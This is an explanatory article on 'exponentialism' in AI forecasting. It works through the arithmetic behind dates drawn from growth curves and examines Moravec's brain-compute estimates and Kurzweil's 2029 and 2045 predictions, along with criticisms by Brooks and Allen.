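# Exponentialism in AI forecasting: the 2029 prediction and other dates drawn from growth curves

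## What exponentialism is and how a growth curve becomes a date

Exponentialism is the habit of basing a prediction on an exponential trend while assuming, without argument, that the trend will continue. The word comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratories from 1997 to 2007 and who considers the habit one of the main reasons forecasts about artificial intelligence go wrong. In AI forecasting, the trend is usually growth in computing power, and the prediction is usually the year when machines will match or far exceed human intelligence. The most famous of these years is 2029, the date that the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives for human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks.

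Brooks (2017) listed seven common errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, posted on his blog on 7 September 2017. MIT Technology Review published the essay on 6 October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, with a subtitle that begins "Mistaken extrapolations". A Decision Management Community digest of the same name lists "Exponentials" as the fifth error. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blog post on Brooks's predictions, he defines this error as claiming without justification that a different process will "follow a Moore's-like law".

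That last condition matters because Brooks does not object to exponential growth itself. In *The End of Moore's Law*, he credits Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with "a solid fifty year run" before declaring it over. He had himself extrapolated the storage of music players in a 2004 magazine article. He objects when a forecaster sees one process double on schedule and takes for granted that another, such as the improvement of AI software, will do the same. In a slightly wider use, "exponentialism" also covers taking for granted that the original process will keep doubling. A forecaster who gives reasons for either expectation is not guilty of exponentialism, even if the forecast is wrong.

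This reasoning has spread beyond futurists. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the AI boom as a series of bets, backed by trillions of dollars, on steepening curves in the technology, in demand for it, and in the supply of chips, power and data.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil gives two dates, sixteen years apart, that accounts of his forecast sometimes merge. The earlier one, 2029, is for human-level AI. On the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can and would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, quotes him giving the date as "by the end of the 2020s".

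The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for the larger transformation he predicts for 2045, when people merge with machine intelligence far greater than their own. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting that we will then "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". He draws both the 2029 and 2045 dates from curves of computing power, but one forecast could be right and the other wrong. If a machine passed a demanding Turing test in 2029, that would support the 2029 forecast but leave the 2045 one almost untested.

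### The four inputs

Every date drawn from a growth curve needs four inputs. The first is a measurable quantity, such as the number of operations per second that a thousand dollars buys. The second is the quantity's growth rate, usually stated as a doubling time. The third is a threshold, which for human-level AI is often an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. The fourth is the claim that the predicted event will happen when the quantity reaches the threshold.

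Past data can inform the quantity and its growth rate, and neuroscience can at least constrain a threshold based on the brain. The final claim is about cause, and a smooth curve is no evidence for it. A computer as fast as a brain would still need a program that uses that speed to do what a brain does.

That claim can also leave unclear which event the date refers to. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks complains that people switch between very different time scales. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed over fifty years of large-scale use. His example of the lag is self-driving cars. He first heard a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987,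 and the leading American service now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. If he is right, a curve of computing power can at best predict when the laboratory demonstration will happen.

A reader commented on the post that the cycles seem to be getting shorter. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about all his earlier examples. He has some historical support, but assuming that the old delays will persist is also extrapolating a trend. Like Kurzweil, he needs to give a reason for expecting his trend to continue.

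### The arithmetic

Suppose the quantity stands at Q₀ today and doubles every d years. After t years it has reached Q₀ × 2^(t/d). Set that equal to the threshold, solve for t, and the result is the formula behind every date drawn from an exponential curve:

years to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Log₂ of a number is how many times 1 must double to reach that number. A quantity at a millionth of its threshold needs log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, doublings to reach it. Those take about 20 years if the doubling time is 12 months, 30 years if it is 18 months and 40 years if it is 24 months. The table also covers quantities at a thousandth and a billionth of their thresholds.

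| Gap to the threshold | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | about 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Millionfold | about 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| Billionfold | about 30 | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

Reading down a column shows why extrapolators feel safe. The date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a large error in the threshold moves the date relatively little. If a forecaster sets the threshold a thousand times too low, the correction adds only ten doublings, or 15 years at the middle rate. A critic may show that nobody knows the brain's computing speed to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three doublings.

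The date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold, because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. Changing it from 18 to 24 months adds ten years in the millionfold case, about as much as a hundredfold error in the threshold would. An error of this size is plausible. *The Other Exponentials* (2004), Brooks's own article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time of Moore's law as 18 months, while the usual figure today is about two years.

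If both inputs are uncertain, with a doubling time of 12 to 24 months and a threshold that may be a thousand times too high or too low, the wait could be from 10 to 60 years. A forecaster who uses the middle values in the table will announce 30 years without making any error in the calculation.

The choice of quantity can matter more than either number. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, applies this arithmetic to quantum computers, which could in principle break much of today's encryption by finding the prime factors of large numbers. In 2001 a group at IBM factored 15, a four-bit number. By late 2024 the record was a 35-bit number, while the smallest encryption keys in commercial use have 1,024 bits. Measured by the size of the number, the record had doubled 31 times in 23 years, and Brooks grants that progress "has been quite exponential". The target was another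 989 doublings away. He estimates that reaching it will take perhaps another 500 years, though his own figures give about 730.

If we count bits instead, the record has doubled about three times in 23 years, and reaching the target would take fewer than five more doublings, or about 36 years at that rate. The records, the target and the formula are the same in both calculations. Either curve fits two data points perfectly, so choosing between four decades and seven centuries requires some understanding of how quantum computers improve.

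### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

All of this holds only while the growth really is exponential. Axios glosses the word as "number keeps going up faster", which is true but too loose, since plenty of other curves steepen as well. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period:

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d)

*Machines of Loving Grace* explains that "singularity" refers to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. An exponential function has no such point, since its doubling time stays constant and it never reaches infinity. The word is therefore an odd name for a date on an exponential trend. Kurzweil's 2045 is the year his curve passes a level he chose.

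Hyperbolic growth does have one. Here the growth rate itself rises with the size of the quantity, and in the simplest case the curve is

Q(t) = C / (t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and infinitely many of them fit into twenty years. The threshold then hardly matters: on this curve the quantity reaches a thousand times its starting level about a week before the end and a million times about ten minutes before. Heinz von Foerster's population model of 1960, with its infinity on 13 November 2026, has very nearly this form. No real population can become infinite, so t* is best read as a date by which the model must have failed.

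An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out looking exponential and then runs into a ceiling K:

Q(t) = K / (1 + ((K − Q₀)/Q₀) × e^(−rt))

The constant r sets the early growth rate. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the quantity has reached half of K, and flattens from there on. Total cases in an epidemic follow this S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, because the disease eventually runs short of people to infect. Sceptics of AI forecasts often point out that every exponential ends this way, and Brooks told Econlib (2018) that "there are limits on everything we have developed". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the sceptics' claim an annoying talking point but concedes that it is "technically true".

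Whether the slogan affects a date depends on where the ceiling lies. If the ceiling is twice as high as the threshold, the bend in the curve delays the date by one doubling time. If it is only one percent higher, the delay is between six and seven doubling times, or about ten years at 18 months each. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the event never happens. These cases look almost identical on a chart in the early years. Saying only that the trend must end therefore gives no reason to change the date, but a good fit so far doesn't rule out a ceiling below the threshold.

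### Calibration

The standard way to judge forecasts this uncertain is by their calibration, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Overconfidence here means stating too narrow a range.

A forecaster can therefore be overconfident about a date and still be right. The forecaster whose inputs allow anything from 10 to 60 years might announce year 30 as a near-certainty. If the event comes in year 30, the date was correct, but the certainty was still unjustified, because the forecaster had no grounds to exclude inputs that would have put the event decades earlier or later. Similarly, someone who swears that a die will land on four is right one time in six. Distinguishing skill from luck takes many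 forecasts with stated probabilities, not a single success.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about AI and robotics, self-driving cars and human spaceflight, and he has promised to grade them every January until 2050. He states them as bounds: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. These bounds commit him to less than a specific date would. He gives no probabilities, so a reader can count how many predictions were right but can't tell whether he was 60% or 99% sure of them.

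Brooks judges that his predictions have "held up pretty well", and that those that missed were mostly too optimistic. He also writes that he did not foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow, though he had made no specific prediction about them. Total launches went from 46 to 582 in eight years, which he calculates as sustained growth of 38% a year. At that rate, the total for this large and complicated piece of hardware doubled roughly every 26 months.

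## Moravec's dates for computers that match the human brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was already estimating by the early 1970s when computers would match the brain. His best-known estimates are in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and a 1998 paper. In both, he compared a small piece of the nervous system with a computer program that does a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and projected the falling price of computing forward to find when a machine would reach that level. Several of his dates for the hardware have now passed, so we can check whether human-level ability arrived with it.

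### From the retina to the whole brain

The piece he chose was the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programmers had already written code to detect edges and movement, which he took to be the retina's main job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, counted a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each reporting on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes

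1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 reports per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain.

*Mind Children* gives the same figure for the retina but only 10¹³ for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec (2004) explained that he had scaled up by the number of neurons in the book and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch alone raised the threshold tenfold.

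Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess at a speed equivalent to 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures consistent. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

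### From the threshold to a date

To turn the 10¹⁴ figure into a year, Moravec also needed a price. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, say with "brains" at about $1,000. He expected supercomputers to have enough power within a decade, but saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec wrote that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to match the human brain. Computing power at a given price had doubled about every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the 1990s. At rates like these, he expected the gap to close in two or three decades. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

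He had made several earlier forecasts of this kind:

| Forecast made | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, on an Apollo-scale budget | In about 10 years | Nobody funded the project |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with a weapons laboratory's level of effort | In about 20 years | Supercomputers had this speed by 1998 |
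| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | A $6 million machine did it by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Graphics chips offered this speed per $1,000 by 2020 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 | A $10,000 graphics chip did it by 2020 |

By Moravec's estimates, the brain was about a million times faster than the computers of the day in both the 1970s and 1999. In the 1970s his laboratory's computers performed about a million operations per second, and he estimated that the brain performed a trillion. He concluded in an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, that the gap could close in ten years. By 1999 an ordinary personal computer was about a hundred times faster than those machines, but his estimate for the brain had also risen a hundredfold.

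### The hardware arrived without the ability

AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, a web page that lists his forecast as failed, says he confidently predicted in *Mind Children* that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. This is doubtful, because the book gives 2010 as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power. Social Science Research Council's *Mind Children*, a description of the book, says Moravec expected human equivalence in machines "within forty years", or by about 2028.

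His other dates for the ability itself vary. Replying to critics in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote of working towards "AI around 2020". In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2040 for a machine with human intellectual capabilities. He also expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Households in 2010 could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but no robot that did all four jobs.

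The hardware forecasts were much more accurate. Moravec reported that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second, well within the date and budget in *Mind Children*. If the price of computing halves every one to two years, the same money would have bought 10¹⁴ operations per second between about 2007 and 2011, close to the decade he allowed in 1998.

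Cheap hardware took longer. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives up to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000. At the same rates, the price would take three to seven years to fall another tenfold, to Moravec's $1,000, which would still be within his deadline of 2030. This comparison favors Moravec, because the V100 figure is a peak speed for arithmetic, while he rated computers by how fast they ran ordinary benchmark programs.

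It also leaves out memory. Moravec estimated that a brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, hold about 100 terabytes. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), even a recent chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has at most 288 gigabytes, about 1/350 of that.

AI in those years was far from human-level. Moravec described navigation systems of 2004 that ran at about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. By 2020 programs could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people, but no program matched people across intellectual tasks in general.

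Moravec could answer that the early supercomputers were a weak test of his prediction because nobody had used them for robotics, or that his threshold was too low. But by 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, thousands of times his figure for a brain, and nobody had a human-level program to run on it. Unless a mind needs even more computing power than that, having enough hardware to run one isn't sufficient to produce one.

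### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

The requirement could be higher, and how much higher depends on which features of the brain a computer has to reproduce. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to an estimate based on counting signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

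The answer also depends on how a model determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith gets about 10¹³ for the whole brain using the very simple units of artificial neural networks. The total rises to about 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, but he thinks this is more than the task requires. The most detailed model he lists might need 10²⁴.

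Moravec avoids this choice by considering only what the retina does, but his method requires a complete account of what it does. The retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least ten thousand times his figure. The brain is a thousand to a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether we compare neurons, volume, energy use or synapses. Carlsmith combines these figures into a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain.

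Anders Sandberg objected in the peer commentary that the retina is too specialised to stand for the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". An example in Carlsmith's report illustrates Moravec's point. Someone who didn't know how a V100 chip works, and counted one operation per transistor per clock cycle, would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times what it can do. Counting a brain's parts could lead us to overestimate its computation in the same way, though a model that is too simple could leave out something essential.

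The date formula turns each range into a delay between its lowest and highest thresholds:

| Basis of the estimate | Range, operations per second | Doublings | Delay at 12 months each | Delay at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | about 13 | 13 years | 27 years |
| Retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10²⁰ | about 27 | 27 years | 53 years |
| Models of neuron firing | 10¹³ to 10²⁴ | about 37 | 37 years | 73 years |

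A tenfold error makes little difference to a forecast several decades long, but these ranges can be as long as the forecast. Carlsmith uses his judgement to narrow them. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

Newer work has not settled how much computation a brain does, a question that according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) "has no canonical answer". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts a simulation of a mouse brain at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same as Moravec's figure for a human brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of roughly 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ for a human brain.

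### Moravec's case that software follows hardware

Moravec used the history of AI to support his assumption that programs would appear once machines were fast enough. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the field needed more computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while AI researchers, short of money, kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

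The economist Robin Hanson suspected a selection effect. Chess, vision and speech had improved with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, where faster hardware gave no particular reason to expect progress. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that under the conditions of the time computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He also argued that evolution had produced intelligence by trial and error, in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, so engineers could develop it in small steps too.

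Moravec gave reasons of this kind, so his forecast isn't exponentialism in Brooks's strict sense, although his reasons don't support a date as precise as the one he calculated. Later progress has favoured him over McCarthy on the main point. Carlsmith counts the availability of computing power as a key contributor to recent advances in AI. However, Moravec's threshold leaves out what much of that computing power is used for.

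### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's 10¹⁴ is the speed needed to run a finished mind. Modern AI developers first have to train a system, adjusting it over a huge number of examples until it performs well. Carlsmith cites the image classifier ResNet-152, which needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a mind takes a billion times as much computation as running it for one second. Moravec's $1,000 computer could run the mind in real time but would need about 32 years to train it. If training took a billion times as much computation as running the mind for an hour, the same computer would need more than 100,000 years. We can't tell from the brain's speed which ratio is closer to the truth. Human learning doesn't settle the question either, because people seem to learn language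 from far less material than large neural networks do. *Hostages* (2026) puts the training data of the largest networks at about 10¹³ words, compared with the 10⁸ to 10⁹ words a person encounters by adulthood.

Moravec recognized the difference between training a system and running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into "myriads of individual robots". But he used the idea to argue that robots could run on modest processors, and he still based his date on the $1,000 machine. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, later used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when training would become affordable. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the use of such biological comparisons to predict dates.

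Copying also undermines Moravec's argument that nobody would devote a supercomputer to imitating one person, because the developer can spread the cost of training over every copy. According to a paper that Carlsmith quotes, training a leading system could cost $100 million by 2020. That sum buys 100,000 times as much computing as the $1,000 home computer on which Moravec based his forecast, a lead of about 17 doublings, or 17 to 33 years.

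## How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 and 2045

Like Moravec, Kurzweil compares the falling price of computing with an estimate of the brain's computing power. But Moravec extrapolated from a few decades of falling prices, while Kurzweil fits a curve to a century of them and claims that it reflects a general law. In his curve, each doubling also takes less time than the one before. This acceleration changes the hardware date behind 2029 by only a few years, but without it the hardware for his Singularity would not arrive until the 2060s.

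### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applies his law to every evolutionary process, including technology, which he sees as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that each stage of such a process yields better methods that help create the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The "returns" of the process, such as speed and cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially. Success also attracts more money and effort, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

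Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 "famous calculators and computers", going back to the electromechanical machines that processed the American census of 1890. It shows their price-performance, measured as the computation per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five types of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curve upwards. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966 and about every year by 2001.

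He put the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. To get the bend, he adds the resources that go into computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution is

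W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also rises exponentially. It becomes very steep but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil notes that a stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W², would reach infinity in finite time, but he rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. Kurzweil (2006) replied to criticism from the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He explained that he meant "singularity" as a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not with a point of infinity.

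The equations give a reason for a bend, but its size comes from the chart. Kurzweil's fitted curve is

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. On this curve, in 2023 $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for one brain, and in 2049 it buys 10²⁶, his figure for ten billion brains. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate for 2000, those dates would be about 2026 and 2066. The 2049 date therefore depends on a pace of improvement that nobody had observed when he made the forecast.

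### Why he expects the trend to outlive Moore's law

Moore's law covers only the last of the five hardware types, and in 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it would end "no later than the year 2019", when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He thinks that every type of hardware follows an S-curve, that engineers turn to another type as one nears its ceiling, and that the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that computing went through four such "paradigms" before Moore's law.

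Kurzweil also answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they run short of food and space. He argues that technology draws on the tools that earlier technology provides and on human ingenuity in a changing market, and he considers both "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy set a physical limit, but growth in his models does not come near it this century.

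Kurzweil gives reasons for expecting the hardware trend to continue, so Brooks's charge of exponentialism doesn't fit him well on that point. But the reasons don't fully justify his confidence. Four successful changes of hardware are a small sample, and a change that came ten years late would make a predicted date wrong even if the law held. He expected the sixth type of hardware to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and to take over in the 2010s. In 2026, companies still train AI systems on silicon integrated circuits.

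### The steps to 2045

Kurzweil calculated the date of the Singularity in his 2005 book, and AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation with page references. The brain figure in the table comes from the book's appendix.

| Step | Figure | Page | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain, calculations per second | 10¹⁶ | Appendix, 493 | Estimate |
| All living human brains | 10²⁶ | 113 | The same estimate, times ten billion people |
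| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 119 | Extrapolation of measured prices |
| World spending on computing per year | over $10¹¹ in 2005, $10¹² by 2030 | 119–120 | Estimate, then assumption |
| What $1,000 buys by the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 120 | Extrapolation |
| Machine capacity that makes a Singularity | A billion times all human brains | 120 | Kurzweil's choice |

A year's spending of a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, when $1,000 buys at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, a trillion dollars buys at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, it buys 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times as much. Kurzweil says the mid-2040s increase is a Singularity, but the early-2030s one is not, because it does not expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

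Of these inputs, only the past prices and, roughly, the 2005 spending are based on measurements. Even the spending is uncertain, because the main text puts it at over $100 billion a year, while *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives it as "already about one trillion dollars".

The 2045 date depends most on the last row, which has the least support. AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billionfold excess over human brainpower should transform the world when a year's output equal to all human brains would not, though it allows that the figure might make sense as an upper bound. By the book's numbers, machine capacity grows about tenfold every 17 months between the early 2030s and 2045. If a thousandfold excess were enough, the Singularity would come around 2036, and if it took a trillionfold excess, around 2049. The hardware data give no reason to prefer any of these thresholds.

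AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the whole stock of human brains. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. Kurzweil assumes that machines will think better than people because they are accurate and can always run at full capacity. This assumption is weaker, because a machine can have both advantages and still be worse overall.

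The book's main text is also inconsistent with its appendix. For $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by 2045, price-performance would have to double about every five months. The appendix's fitted curve takes 23 years to cover the same increase, from 2026 to 2049. In 2045 it gives only about 2 × 10²⁴, so the world would have to spend some $40 trillion that year to reach Kurzweil's threshold. With spending of a trillion dollars, the appendix implies a Singularity in 2049. Four years is a small error in a forecast forty years ahead, but 2045 is clearly a less precise date than its fame suggests.

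### 2029 and the software of intelligence

The 2029 date goes back to the time of Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but the hardware forecasts around it have changed a good deal since. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, which he said was "in line with my earlier predictions". By 2030, he expected $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand brains, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

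Four years later, the book projected that $1,000 would buy only 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, equivalent to ten human brains. This was 1/200 of the earlier projection, but the predicted date for human-level AI stayed the same.

One explanation is that Kurzweil expected more computing power by 2029 than a human-level machine would need. His fitted curve reaches the computing capacity of one brain for $1,000 in 2023, six years before that date. A more detailed simulation, with the main irregularities of every neuron and connection, would need more. He estimates 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which the curve reaches for $1,000 in about 2031. But the first human-level machine could cost more than $1,000. According to the same curve, a laboratory could have bought that much computing power for a million dollars in 2023.

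The remaining years before 2029 are for developing the software. Kurzweil says in both works that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expects the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it functions and copying the design. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2005 book, he argues that the overall resolution of brain-scanning tools and the amount of data on the brain both double every year (page 163), and that researchers quickly turn new data into working models (page 147). He concludes that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially and that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

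This part of the argument has a quantity and a doubling time but no threshold. Ten more years of annual doubling would make scanners a thousand times better, but nobody knows whether that is far more than reverse-engineering requires or far too little. AI Impacts similarly criticizes the book for showing that software improves "fast" in some sense without comparing it to hardware or measuring it in years. The date 2029 therefore can't be calculated from these inputs. Kurzweil calculated when the hardware would be cheap enough and then judged that the software would be ready a few years later.

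In 2001, Kurzweil described three ways to scan the brain. Researchers could cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every connection, or improve the scanners that look through the skull. But he thought the "most practical approach" to capturing all the important detail was to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, and he expected that technology to be viable by 2030. This schedule looks tight, because robots that arrived in 2030 would be a year too late for the 2029 machine they were supposed to make possible.

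Kurzweil also mentioned a different route, in which computers would be able to read and model what they had read by the second decade of the century, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. Today's large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, owe much more to this kind of approach than to brain scans. A human-level system by 2029 would therefore confirm his date but not the argument he relied on most.

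### Projected and actual prices

Kurzweil's projections of what $1,000 would buy are specific enough to compare with real prices:

| Year | Text of the 2001 essay | Text of the 2005 book | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | – | 10¹⁵ |
| 2030 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ (early 2030s) | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2045 | – | 10²⁶ (mid-2040s) | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2050 | 2 × 10²⁶ | – | 4 × 10²⁶ |

Carlsmith's figures for the V100 graphics chip work out to 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 in 2020. That is 1/100 of the fitted curve's value for that year and 1/2,000 of the figure in the essay's text. The curve passed 10¹³ in 2013, so real hardware was about seven years behind. This comparison is generous to Kurzweil, as it was to Moravec, and it also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

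For 2000 and later, Kurzweil's forecast counted neural-network calculations, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. The V100 figure already refers to the fast, low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, so this discount doesn't explain a hundredfold gap, even though the two are the same size.

In 2020, $1,000 bought 10¹³ calculations per second, ten doublings short of one brain's worth of computing. Kurzweil had projected that $1,000 would buy that much by 2023. From the 2020 level, it would take until 2030 if price-performance doubled every year, and until 2040 if it doubled every two years. This delay may not matter for the 2029 prediction, since AI developers spend far more than $1,000. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already had the capacity of 40 brains in 2020, by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power.

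The doubling time matters a great deal for the 2045 date. Reaching 10²⁶ for $1,000 would take 43 doublings from the 2020 level, which means 2063 if each takes one year and 2106 if each takes two. More spending could make up part of the difference, but ten times the money saves only a little over three doublings, and world spending cannot grow a billionfold.

### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the software half of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes the three routes to human-level software they considered: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045. Duplication would still require understanding,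 because a scan shows where the brain's parts are but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared this to trying to simulate a bird's flight from only an anatomical diagram.

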